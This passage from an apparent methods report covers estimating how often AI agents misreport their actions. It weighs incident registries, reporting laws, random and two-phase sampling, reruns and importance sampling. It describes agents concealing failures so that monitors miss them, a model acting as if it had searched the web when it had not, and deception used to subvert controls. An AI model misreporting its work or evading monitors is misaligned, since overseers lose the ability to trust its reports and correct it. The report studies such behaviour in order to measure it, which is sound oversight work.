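log odds of failure = γ0 + log(0.10/f0) + γ1x + [γ2 + log(0.02/0.10)]y

When inclusion depends on D alone, sampling changes only the intercept. Here it also changes the slope for misreporting, by log(0.2) = −1.61. The model is still logistic and still fits, but the estimated odds ratio between misreporting and failure is about 2.2 instead of 11. The analyst would conclude that the two misbehaviours are much more weakly associated than they are.

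The estimate of the overall misreporting rate is less distorted if the analyst has those comparison runs and knows that π is 1.2%, because failures are a small part of the population. The weighted estimate is then 5.65% instead of 6%. Public databases provide neither the comparison runs nor π.

### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry*, a catalogue published in September 2026, shows how strongly the way incidents are disclosed can affect what a database contains. Its compilers searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged duplicates to leave 487 records. They class a record as realised harm only if a real party suffered a consequence, so a successful attack staged by researchers normally doesn't count as realised harm.

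| How the case became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |
| All | 487 | 184 (38%) |

If realised harm is the secondary behaviour, this is selection on Y. Researchers publish vulnerabilities before anyone is harmed, while harmless failures in ordinary use rarely attract attention. The 38% therefore reflects the mix of routes into the database and can't be used as the probability that an agent's failure causes harm.

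A generative AI system took the action itself in 336 of the records, and 81 of these (24%) involved realised harm. This share also depends on who publishes. One independent research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm. Leaving it out raises the share to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

#### Autonomy and harm

Among the same 336 records, the share with realised harm appears to rise with autonomy, from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems. The table shows this alongside the share of "field records" (attacks in the wild and safety failures).

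| Autonomy | Records | Field records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) |
| Human approves actions | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 52 (31%) | 40 (24%) |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 33 (56%) | 32 (54%) |

The two percentages rise almost together. Most records about assistants come from researchers looking for vulnerabilities, while most about fully autonomous systems come from the field. Within the field records, realised harm is common at every level, occurring in six of seven records for assistants and 30 of 33 for fully autonomous systems.

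The Registry also reports shares for the full catalogue after giving each autonomy group the same mix of disclosure routes. The shares become 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, and no longer rise steadily.

That does not prove autonomy is harmless. The standardised figures rest partly on one or two field records for systems whose actions a human approves. Harm may also determine the disclosure route, since an incident often becomes a field record because somebody suffered. If autonomy causes harm and harm brings the case to public attention, adjusting for the route removes part of the real effect. The Registry's compilers say that comparing records within a route is not a causal adjustment.

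#### Features that sources leave out

The Registry could not support the analyst's regression even if its selection of cases introduced no bias. It records tool access as unknown for all 487 cases, so the regression has no values for X, write access. For 390 cases, the sources also lack information on whether safety controls worked.

Missing details create a similar problem for estimates of misreporting. A news story about a deleted database may not mention the agent's closing report, and the analyst can't assume that the report was accurate. If half of the stories about misreporting failures left out the misreporting, and the analyst counted those cases as honest, the 12.5% in the example would fall to 6.3%. The Registry marks unsupported fields as unknown, which avoids this mistake but leaves fewer usable records.

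### What the proposed corrections can do

#### Estimating exposure separately

Exposure is how much opportunity there is for harm, measured for example by the number of conversations or runs. An incident count can rise because a system has become more dangerous, because people use it more, or because people report more of its failures. Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate harm and exposure separately and compare how fast each is growing.

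They illustrate this with conversations in which US users sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate that the number of these conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Responses that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the rate per conversation fell from 60% to 33%.

Incident databases contributed little to this result, because they supplied only a lower limit on harm. The main inputs were OpenAI's figures on how many users have such conversations and how its models respond to them. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that 60% of responses were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that. The fall in the rate therefore came from the inputs. The response figures come from conversations that OpenAI describes as challenging, which may have produced worse responses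 than typical conversations would.

With an exposure figure of 100,000 runs, 80 reports would give a failure rate of 0.08% for the invented agent, compared with a true rate of 1.2%. Ten reports of failures with misreporting would give a rate of 0.01%, compared with a true rate of 0.5%. Both estimates are valid lower limits if the reports are accurate and contain no duplicates. The exposure figure does not show how often the agent misreports when nothing else goes wrong.

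#### Trends under stable reporting

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than absolute figures, because biases that stay the same in both periods cancel. For misreporting, this is true of the relative change in the odds, if the two reporting rates, 10% and 2%, don't change. Suppose misreporting falls from 41.7% to 30% of failures. Its share of reports then falls from 12.5% to 7.9%. The odds fall by a factor of 1.67 among both failures and reports, but the drop in percentage points is 11.7 among failures and only 4.6 among reports.

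The assumption is hard to defend for a behaviour that affects detection. Suppose the agent misreports as often as before but more convincingly, so that people report only 1% of its concealed failures. The share of reported failures that involve misreporting then falls from 12.5% to 6.7%, and the agent wrongly appears to have become more honest.

Reporting has not been stable in 2026 either. Searches after the OpenAI incident changed what developers detected, and new laws are changing what they disclose.

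#### Bounds for unreported incidents

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, suggest using bounds developed by the economist Charles Manski, which widen as the share of unreported incidents grows. If that share is ρ and misreporting occurs in a share q of the reports, its share among all failures lies between

(1 − ρ)q and (1 − ρ)q + ρ

In the example, 1,120 of the 1,200 failures are unreported, so ρ is 93.3% and the range is 0.8% to 94.2%. If only 10% were unreported, the range would be 11.3% to 21.3%. Reporting more failures would narrow this range, but not the worst-case limits on the rate among all runs. However, ρ cannot be calculated from a public database.

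An assumption about relative reporting rates is more useful. Suppose the analyst can argue that people are one to ten times as likely to report an open failure as a concealed one. Since 12.5% of the reports involve misreporting, it would then occur in 12.5% to 58.8% of failures. To estimate the rate among all runs, the analyst still has to divide the odds of misreporting among failures by the risk ratio between misreporting and failure. If that ratio is between 5 and 20, the overall rate is between 0.7% and 22%. With a complete record of the failures, the same assumption about the risk ratio gave 3.4% to 12.5%.

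#### E-values

Srivastava and Sah also recommend the E-value, a measure of how strong an unmeasured confounder (a common cause of two variables) would have to be to explain an association between them. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1, it is

RR + √[RR × (RR − 1)]

In the Registry, realised harm is 6.4 times as common for fully autonomous systems as for assistants, so the E-value is 12.3. A confounder that made both full autonomy and realised harm 12.3 times as likely could explain the whole association. Few hidden factors are that strong, so this explanation may seem unlikely.

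Srivastava and Sah describe this value as a minimum for both links, but a weaker link on one side can be enough if the other is stronger. Field records are 6.6 times as common for fully autonomous systems as for assistants. Among assistants, realised harm is 65 times as common in field records as in the rest. By the formula from which the E-value comes, a confounder with links of 6.6 and 65 could produce a risk ratio of up to

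(6.6 × 65) / (6.6 + 65 − 1) = 6.1

which is nearly all of the observed 6.4. Disclosure route may not be a true confounder, but the calculation shows how little comfort an E-value of 12.3 should give here.

The E-value also addresses a different problem from selective reporting. In the case where visible damage raised the odds ratio to 6.26, the increase occurred because the database received more reports of one kind of failure, not because of a common cause.

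### What reporting duties would add

Mandatory reporting could reduce the dependence on news coverage, but the reporting duties in force in late 2026 are narrow and have their own rules for which incidents are included.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines by the computing power used to train them. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The state's reporting form must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It does not have to ask for a denominator, such as the number of runs in the same period.

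Three of the law's four kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count. An analyst who wants to know how often serious failures involve deception would therefore be working with incidents selected partly on Y, the deception itself.

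A rule like this can have a large effect on the share of reports that involve misreporting. Suppose that a company discovers a fifth of the 500 failures with misreporting and must report them all because they involve deception. It must report the 700 failures without misreporting only if they cause serious harm, which 1% do. The regulator then receives 100 reports with misreporting and 7 without, so the share is 93%, compared with 12.5% in the news database for the same agent. Ordinary misreporting would fall far below California's threshold, so the real reports will cover much rarer events than the ones in this example.

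California officials said that even the Hugging Face incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes.

Outside researchers will see little of what California collects. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the first annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information is due on 1 January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois as the other states that have enacted frontier AI laws covering incident reporting. Mengesha and colleagues say that New York's law takes effect in 2027 and, like California's, does not require public disclosure of the reports.

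The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required this incident to be reported but may not cover future ones. A separate duty covers high-risk systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (Lewis Silkin, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for these systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for those built into regulated products. This second duty will probably produce few reports before then.

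The EU's monitoring rules come closest to requiring denominators. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU AI Act and its code of practice require providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after release. Neither specifies a method of analysis, so a provider could count runs but would have no standard way to combine that count with its incident reports.

US federal policy is less settled. Hoefer reports that a White House task force has told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and that an official is still designing the process. The incident practices that three federal agencies published in October 2026 are voluntary.

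GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This would reduce selection on severity and add failures that harmed nobody. The reports would still cover only failures that somebody discovered, so agents that conceal their actions well enough would remain underrepresented.

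## What extra data would make secondary behaviours estimable?

The analyst's 1,200 flagged transcripts contain no information about how the agent behaves when it does not fail. A company can collect the missing data in several ways, which differ a lot in cost and in what they reveal about misreporting.

### The failure rate

The failure rate π is the easiest extra data to collect, since the company only has to count its runs. It fixes the weight of the failures in the overall average, but misreporting in the other runs remains unknown, so the overall misreporting rate could still be anywhere between the earlier limits of 0.5% and 99.3%.

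Knowing π helps more when failures are common. In Ozer and colleagues' coding experiment, agents cheated in 64.4% of runs. According to the keyword search, they left the faulty test out of 81.5% of their reports on those runs. From these two figures alone, the share of all reports that left it out must be between 52% and 88%. The same search put the actual share at 62%.

### A random sample of ordinary runs

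Suppose the company draws 1,000 of the month's runs at random and the analyst checks the closing report of each one. About 60 will misstate what the agent did, which gives a misreporting rate of 6% with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5% to 7.5%. The analyst doesn't need π or a risk ratio, or to know which of the runs contain unauthorised actions.

The random sample is poor evidence about failures, though, because it will contain only about 12 of them. If 5 of those involve misreporting, the 95% interval for the misreporting rate among failures runs from 15% to 72%. The 1,200 flagged transcripts narrow that interval to between 38.9% and 44.5%, but they barely improve the estimate for all runs. If the analyst identifies the failures in the random sample and uses the flagged transcripts' misreporting rate of 41.7% for them, the standard error of the overall rate falls only from 0.75 to 0.72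 percentage points.

Together, the two datasets also supply the risk ratio that the analyst previously had to assume:

risk ratio = odds of misreporting among failures / odds among all runs = 0.714 / 0.064 = 11.2

The 95% confidence interval is about 8.4 to 14.9.

A rare secondary behaviour needs a much larger sample. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in samples of real ChatGPT traffic, using an AI model to grade the responses. They found extremist content in 4.6 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4. A random sample of 1,000 responses would contain no extremist content about 95% of the time. Their sample of about 700,000 had at least a 99.5% chance of including ten or more examples of any behaviour that occurs in 2.9 of every 100,000 responses. At such low rates, the grader also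 has to be extremely accurate, because wrongly flagging one response in 20,000 would add 5 per 100,000 to the measured rate.

### Comparison runs with unknown failure status

Sometimes a company has a random sample of runs, but nobody has checked them for failures. Lancaster and Imbens (1996), in *Case-Control Studies with Contaminated Controls*, study the equivalent problem in economics. One sample contains only people who made a certain choice, such as joining the labour force. The other is a random sample of the whole population, which records people's characteristics but not their choices. The people in this random sample are the controls, and they are "contaminated" because some of them made the choice too.

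Bayes' rule shows what the two samples determine:

P(X = x | D = 1) / P(X = x) = P(D = 1 | X = x) / π

The left side is observable, so the samples give the failure risk at each x as a multiple of the unknown π. In the running example, 71.7% of failures and 50% of all runs have write access, so the failure risk is 1.43π with write access and 0.57π without it. The ratio of these risks is 2.53, whereas a sample of failures and confirmed non-failures gives the odds ratio, 2.56. If the company also knows π, it can calculate the risks themselves, 1.72% and 0.68%.

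The usual shortcut of fitting an ordinary logistic regression no longer works, as Imbens and Lancaster (1993) show. The odds that a pooled run came from the failure sample are proportional to its failure risk, not to its odds of failure. Risk and odds are almost the same when failures are rare. But if the failure risk were 40% with write access and 20% without it, the regression would give an odds ratio of 2 instead of 2.67.

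Small samples can cause further problems when the outcome is common, even if π is known. Imbens and Lancaster consider one simple estimator with 50 people from each sample and a choice that 90% of the population makes. If the feature has no effect, the estimator has a 35.5% chance of giving no finite answer.

#### What this adds about misreporting

If the comparison runs have only X recorded, they tell the analyst nothing about misreporting outside the failures. If somebody has also checked their closing reports, they are simply the random sample already described, and the analyst can go further by subtraction. Among runs with write access, 8% involve misreporting overall. Failures make up 1.72% of these runs and involve misreporting 46.5% of the time, so the rate among the non-failures must be

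(0.08 − 0.0172 × 0.465) / 0.9828 = 7.3%

The analyst gets this figure without identifying any non-failures. Kato, Kozai and Inokuchi (2025) use the same decomposition in *PUATE* to estimate the average effect of a treatment from one group known to have received it and another whose treatment is unknown. They note that the method must estimate each unit's chance of treatment. For the analyst, that is the failure risk at each x, which again requires π.

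The comparison runs set an upper limit on π. Runs with both write access and misreporting make up 4% of the random sample and 33.3% of the failures, so π can be at most 0.04/0.333 = 12%, which it would reach only if every such run in the random sample were a failure. The comparison runs set no lower limit. Liu, Yeh and colleagues (2024), in *Positive and Unlabeled Data*, prove that any smaller value of π fits the data equally well unless the analyst restricts how the features can be distributed, because some of the supposed failures in the random sample could always be non-failures with the same features.

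Machine-learning researchers call this kind of dataset positive and unlabelled. *Single-sample versus case-control sampling scheme for Positive Unlabeled data* (2023) distinguishes two versions, in which the unlabelled data are either a random sample of the whole population or what remains after the known positives are removed. If the company removed 960 known failures from its logs, only 240 of the other 99,040 runs would be failures, or 0.24% instead of 1.2%. Mistaking this remainder for the whole population would cause a small error here but a large one for an agent that fails often.

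#### When the known failures are unusual

Most of these methods assume that known and hidden failures have the same distribution of features. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) calls this standard assumption "selected completely at random". The assumption is doubtful in medicine. Liu and colleagues cite a prostate cancer study in which 20% to 40% of the controls had undetected cancer. Undetected cases probably have milder symptoms than diagnosed ones.

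The assumption that failures are equally likely to be detected with or without the secondary behaviour is especially doubtful for an agent that hides its failures. Suppose a monitor catches 660 of the 700 failures that the agent reports honestly and 300 of the 500 that it misreports. Misreporting then occurs in 31.3% of the detected failures, compared with 41.7% of all failures, and the estimated risk ratio is 7.1 instead of 11.2.

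Liu and colleagues let the two kinds of failure have different distributions, provided that the log of the ratio between those distributions is linear in the features. They treat non-failures the same way. They prove that the data then determine π, except that the data can't show which of the two groups in the random sample is the failures. Assuming that failures are the minority resolves this. The proof uses features that can take any numerical value, so it would not help the analyst, who has only two yes-or-no variables.

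*Explaining Recruitment to Extremism* (2021) takes a simpler approach. It compares known recruits with survey respondents, a few of whom may also be recruits, and builds the share of recruits in the population into the model.

The failure sample can also be contaminated, because monitors sometimes flag runs that did not fail. *Robust and Efficient Case-Control Studies with Contaminated Case Pools* (Dai and Chen, 2026) gives a method for handling a pool of patients that includes some who are not true cases. Researchers check the true status of a small subset, predict it for everyone else, and correct for the bias from the predictions. The method also covers secondary outcomes.

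### Rerunning the collected prompts

A company that still has the prompts that led to failures can run the agent on them again. A prompt here means everything the agent receives before it starts work, including its instructions, files and tools. The company includes every rerun in the data, whether or not the agent fails again, so the results for each prompt are not selected by outcome. However, the data still covers only prompts that had led to a failure.

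Suppose prompt h makes up a share p(h) of deployment, and that the agent fails on it with probability r(h) and misreports with probability m(h). The prompt then makes up a share r(h)p(h)/π of the collected failures, and the misreporting rate across one rerun of each is

sum over h of m(h) × r(h) × p(h) / π

How close this comes to the true rate depends on why misreporting and failure are correlated. If prompts in the running example differ only in whether they give the agent write access, misreporting occurs in 28.3% × 4% + 71.7% × 8% = 6.9% of reruns. That is close to the true 6% because most of the correlation arises within prompts, and rerunning removes that part.

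Suppose instead that one prompt in ten is difficult. The agent fails on 10% of the difficult prompts and misreports on 50%, while on the rest it fails on 0.22% and misreports on 1.1%. Within each group the two behaviours are unrelated. The overall rates are still about 1.2% and 6%, but difficult prompts account for 83% of the failures, so the agent misreports in about 42% of the reruns, which is no closer to the overall rate than the figure from the original failures.

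In theory, the company can also correct for the choice of prompts. A prompt enters the collection with probability r(h), which the company can estimate by rerunning the prompt many times, so it can weight each prompt by 1/r(h). For the write-access prompts, this gives exactly 6%. But estimating each r(h) to within about 20% takes around 25 new failures per prompt, or 2.5 million reruns in total for the 1,200 prompts. Prompts on which the agent never fails would still be missing. Using a random sample of all the prompts would take far fewer reruns.

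Where the rerun begins also matters. If the analyst keeps each flagged transcript up to the closing report and regenerates only the report, every rerun still contains the unauthorised action. The analyst can then estimate misreporting only among failures, however many times the agent writes the report.

#### Random prompts against selected ones

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested how much the choice of prompts matters. They took a uniform sample of user messages from the previous model's traffic, kept each conversation up to that message, and had a new model write the next response. They compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates after release. As a baseline, they used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour.

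The table compares GPT-5.4's results on the selected prompts with its rates in production.

| Category | Unsafe responses to selected prompts | Rate in production |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% |
| Violence | 16.9% | 0.014% |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.005% |

Multiplying one column by a single factor won't give the other. Violent content was about 2.5 times as common as sexual content on the selected prompts, but in production sexual content was eight times as common as violent content.

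Selected prompts could still be useful for tracking changes between models, though they were less reliable than random prompts in one test. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which a category's production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The random prompts predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases (92%) and the selected prompts in 7 (54%). This comparison slightly understates the accuracy of the selected prompts, because three of their six misses were ties in the extremism category, where no model gave an unsafe response. Without the ties, the selected prompts were right in 7 of 10 cases.

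The forecasts from random prompts did less well against another baseline, which assumes that each rate stays the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found no evidence that their forecasts were better than this baseline overall, although they were better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially.

People outside the developer can use public prompts instead. Williams and colleagues reran 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic.

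#### When rerunning is impossible

Nobody can rerun a model that its developer has withdrawn, unless someone kept the weights. A newer version under the same name can't replace it, since the two may misbehave at different rates. Incident databases usually lack the full prompt, and a news story about an agent that deleted a database won't include the files the agent saw.

Even a developer with full records can struggle to recreate the conditions of a run. Williams and colleagues checked this by having GPT-5.4 respond again to conversations from its own traffic, so that neither the model nor the prompts changed. For many of the categories with the largest forecast errors, the difference between the new and original responses explained most of the error. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the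 web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. They suspect the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between their sampling software and the production system.

Tools are a more lasting obstacle. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and services that have since changed, and letting it act on live systems could cause the harm the company wants to measure. Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools' responses, then showed an AI judge a real and a simulated run side by side and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated run only 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the simulating model had the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Few companies keep such complete records,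 and the test used only runs for which OpenAI had the full state of the code.

### Importance sampling

When failures are rare, collecting them by rerunning the model takes many runs, because almost every run is uneventful. Importance sampling instead draws runs from a distribution in which failures are common, then weights each run to correct for the change. The analyst can calculate how much the new distribution changed each run's probability. Red teams also make failures more common, but nobody knows how much they have raised the probability of each run.

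Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply this to harmful answers. They alter a model's internal activations to make it less safe, collect answers from the altered version, and weight each answer by

probability under the original model / probability under the version that produced it

A language model assigns a probability to every word it generates, so anyone with the weights of both the original model and the altered version can calculate how likely an answer is under each. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered version does so in 10% of tries. Among 500 answers from the altered version, about 50 are harmful. If each of those was 1,000 times as likely under the altered version, each counts as 0.001, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001, the correct rate. The altered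 version must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original could, or the estimate will be too low. Angell and colleagues ensure this by mixing some of the original model into the altered one.

They tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests, without trying to bypass the models' safety training. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. Importance sampling matched the rates from these 10,000 samples with 10 to 20 times fewer, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

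The estimates apply only to the exact wording of each request. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of nearly every request. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst paraphrase. We can therefore learn little about deployment from precise estimates for a handful of prompts, unless those prompts are a fair sample of the ones the model receives there.

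#### Using it for a second behaviour

The analyst could also label each weighted answer for a secondary behaviour and estimate how often that behaviour accompanies a rare failure. But a sampler built to produce one kind of event may produce very few examples of another. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works better when the question changes. It uses only the original model. At several points during generation, it pauses a large set of unfinished answers, groups them by how likely they seem to end in the rare event, copies some in the sparse groups and drops some in the crowded ones, then adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is unbiased however the answers are grouped, and it remains unbiased if the analyst later changes the definition of the event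 and reuses the same samples.

Estimating the overall misreporting rate doesn't require these methods, because ordinary sampling easily finds a behaviour that occurs in 6% of runs. The methods are more useful for studying what happens in failures that occur once in 10,000 runs. They have not been tested much on agents. Angell and colleagues studied single answers from models without step-by-step reasoning. Over many turns, each run's weight is a product of one ratio per turn, so a few runs could dominate the estimate.

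Estimates for extremely rare events can also be unreliable. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in very small models. They note that one method tends to overestimate, while some others often return exactly zero because the search never finds an input that triggers the event. A zero from such a method is therefore not evidence that the behaviour never happens.

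When the weights are private, the analyst can still estimate how often prompts from an artificial distribution cause a rare behaviour. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) turn random numbers into prompts and search step by step for prompts that produce extremely long or repetitive answers, tracking the probability at each step. They needed as few as 200 queries. They present their results as a way to compare models under controlled conditions, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

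### Two-phase sampling

For a company that runs its own agent, the most practical option is to decide in advance which runs people will review. Medical researchers call this two-phase sampling. They collect cheap measurements on everyone, use them to choose a smaller group, and make the expensive measurements only on that group. For an AI agent, the steps are:

1. Log every run, with enough context for a reviewer to judge it.
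2. Score every run cheaply, for example with an automatic monitor.
3. Set a review rate for each range of scores, and draw runs at random at those rates.
4. Have reviewers label each selected run for both the failure and the secondary behaviour.
5. Weight each reviewed run by one over its review rate.

Suppose the monitor flags 2,000 of the 100,000 runs, including 960 of the 1,200 failures. Misreporting occurs in 600 flagged runs and 5,400 unflagged ones. The company reviews 1,000 runs from each group and, on average, gets the following results.

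| Group | Runs | Reviewed | Weight | Failures found | Misreporting found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 480 | 300 |
| Unflagged | 98,000 | 1,000 | 98 | 2.4 | 55.1 |
| All | 100,000 | 2,000 | | 482.4 | 355.1 |

The raw misreporting rate is 17.8%, but the weighted estimate is (300 × 2 + 55.1 × 98) / 100,000 = 6%. The same weights give a failure rate of 1.2%, so the company doesn't need to know π beforehand.

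The monitor doesn't have to be accurate either, because the weights depend only on its score. Suppose again that it catches 660 honestly reported failures and 300 misreported ones. Among the flagged failures alone, the misreporting rate is 31.3%. Reviews of unflagged runs also find some of the 240 missed failures, 200 of which involve misreporting, and with the right weights the estimate averages about 41.7%. Nobody can correct an incident database this way, because the chance that a concealed failure reaches it is unknown.

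#### Dividing the reviews

A simple random sample of 2,000 runs would contain 24 failures, compared with 482 under the two-phase design. However, the two-phase design estimates overall misreporting less precisely, raising the standard error from 0.53 to 0.71 percentage points, because half of the reviews go to a group that makes up 2% of the runs.

Other ways of dividing the same 2,000 reviews give different results. The last column assumes that misreporting is equally common among caught and missed failures.

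| Flagged runs reviewed | Unflagged runs reviewed | Failures found | Standard error, misreporting among all runs | Standard error, misreporting among failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | | 24 | 0.53 points | 10.1 points |
| 200 | 1,800 | 100 | 0.53 points | 6.2 points |
| 500 | 1,500 | 244 | 0.58 points | 5.7 points |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 482 | 0.71 points | 6.6 points |

Reviewing 200 flagged runs finds four times as many failures as the random sample without making the overall estimate worse. Going from 500 to 1,000 doubles the number of failures found but makes both estimates worse, because the monitor misses a fifth of all failures, and with only 1,000 unflagged runs reviewed, the estimate for all 240 missed failures depends on two or three runs. If the company wants to estimate misreporting only among the failures its monitor catches, the even split is better, with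 a standard error of about 2.3 points.

So the company has to decide which question matters most before it sets the review rates. If engineers mainly want examples of failures to study, they should review the flagged runs. To answer the manager's question, they should spend most of their time on unflagged runs, where 90% of the misreporting occurs.

#### Groups that nobody reviews

Weighting fails if any group has no chance of review, for example because the company deletes all unflagged transcripts. For such cases, Che, Han and Lawless (2022), in *Improving Estimation Efficiency for Two-Phase, Outcome-Dependent Sampling Studies*, favour a conditional likelihood, which models the outcome among the people selected and can be used even when others had no chance of selection. It works in genetic studies that sequence only people with very high or very low values of a trait. It doesn't work for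 a failure-only sample, because D never varies there.

Che and colleagues also note that earlier work found that using estimated selection probabilities can give more precise results than using the known ones. If the company keeps each of the 98,000 unflagged runs with a probability of 1% and gets 1,020 instead of the expected 980, it should weight each kept run by 98,000/1,020, or about 96, instead of 100.

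#### Risk-matched sampling

A company can also use what it knows about each run to choose better comparison runs. *Risk-matched case-control sampling and semiparametric weight calibration for efficient biomarker assessment* (Zhang, Mao and Wang, 2026) describes such a design for studies where a laboratory test is too expensive to give to everyone.

Their design begins with a model that predicts each person's risk of disease from information that is cheap to collect. They sort people into three risk groups, with cut-offs that divide the cases about equally. If the cases would fill less than half of the planned sample, they include every case. Otherwise, they select enough cases to fill half, with more from groups where the model predicts badly. They then choose controls from each risk group in proportion to its cases. Most healthy people are in the low-risk group, so high-risk controls have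 a much greater chance of selection, but everyone has some chance. Ordinary matching can leave some people with no chance, because a healthy person who resembles no case may never be eligible as a control.

Zhang and colleagues simulated cohorts of 10,000 people with a disease rate of about 3% or 8%, and selected 600 people from each. The design did particularly well at estimating interactions. In one setting with the 3% rate, it was 2.4 times as efficient as the benchmark with ordinary weights, and 2.7 times after they adjusted the weights to match known totals from the full cohort.

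That advantage could matter for AI failures, since the likelihood methods for secondary outcomes give badly wrong estimates when they omit an interaction. Task type and tool access would be the information that is easy to collect, and the misreporting label would be the test that takes more work. But the design assumes that researchers know who has the disease before they choose the sample, and a monitor's flags are only a rough guide to which runs failed.

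It also works better for estimating associations than for estimating prevalence. Suppose 90% of the unflagged runs are low-risk but get only a third of the 1,000 unflagged reviews. If misreporting is equally common at every risk level, the standard error of the overall rate rises from 0.71 to about 1.1 percentage points.

#### Which runs developers can sample

No weighting scheme can represent runs that were never logged or that the company may not examine. For OpenAI's estimates, Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, the API and the coding agent Codex. OpenAI's software removed identifying information before the analysis.

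The estimates therefore best describe ordinary consumer chat. For agents, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI's own employees, drawn uniformly from those with a complete record of the code. Neither dataset covers outside customers who run agents through Codex or the API. A company running such agents would have to keep its own logs and set its own review rates to learn how often its agent misreports.
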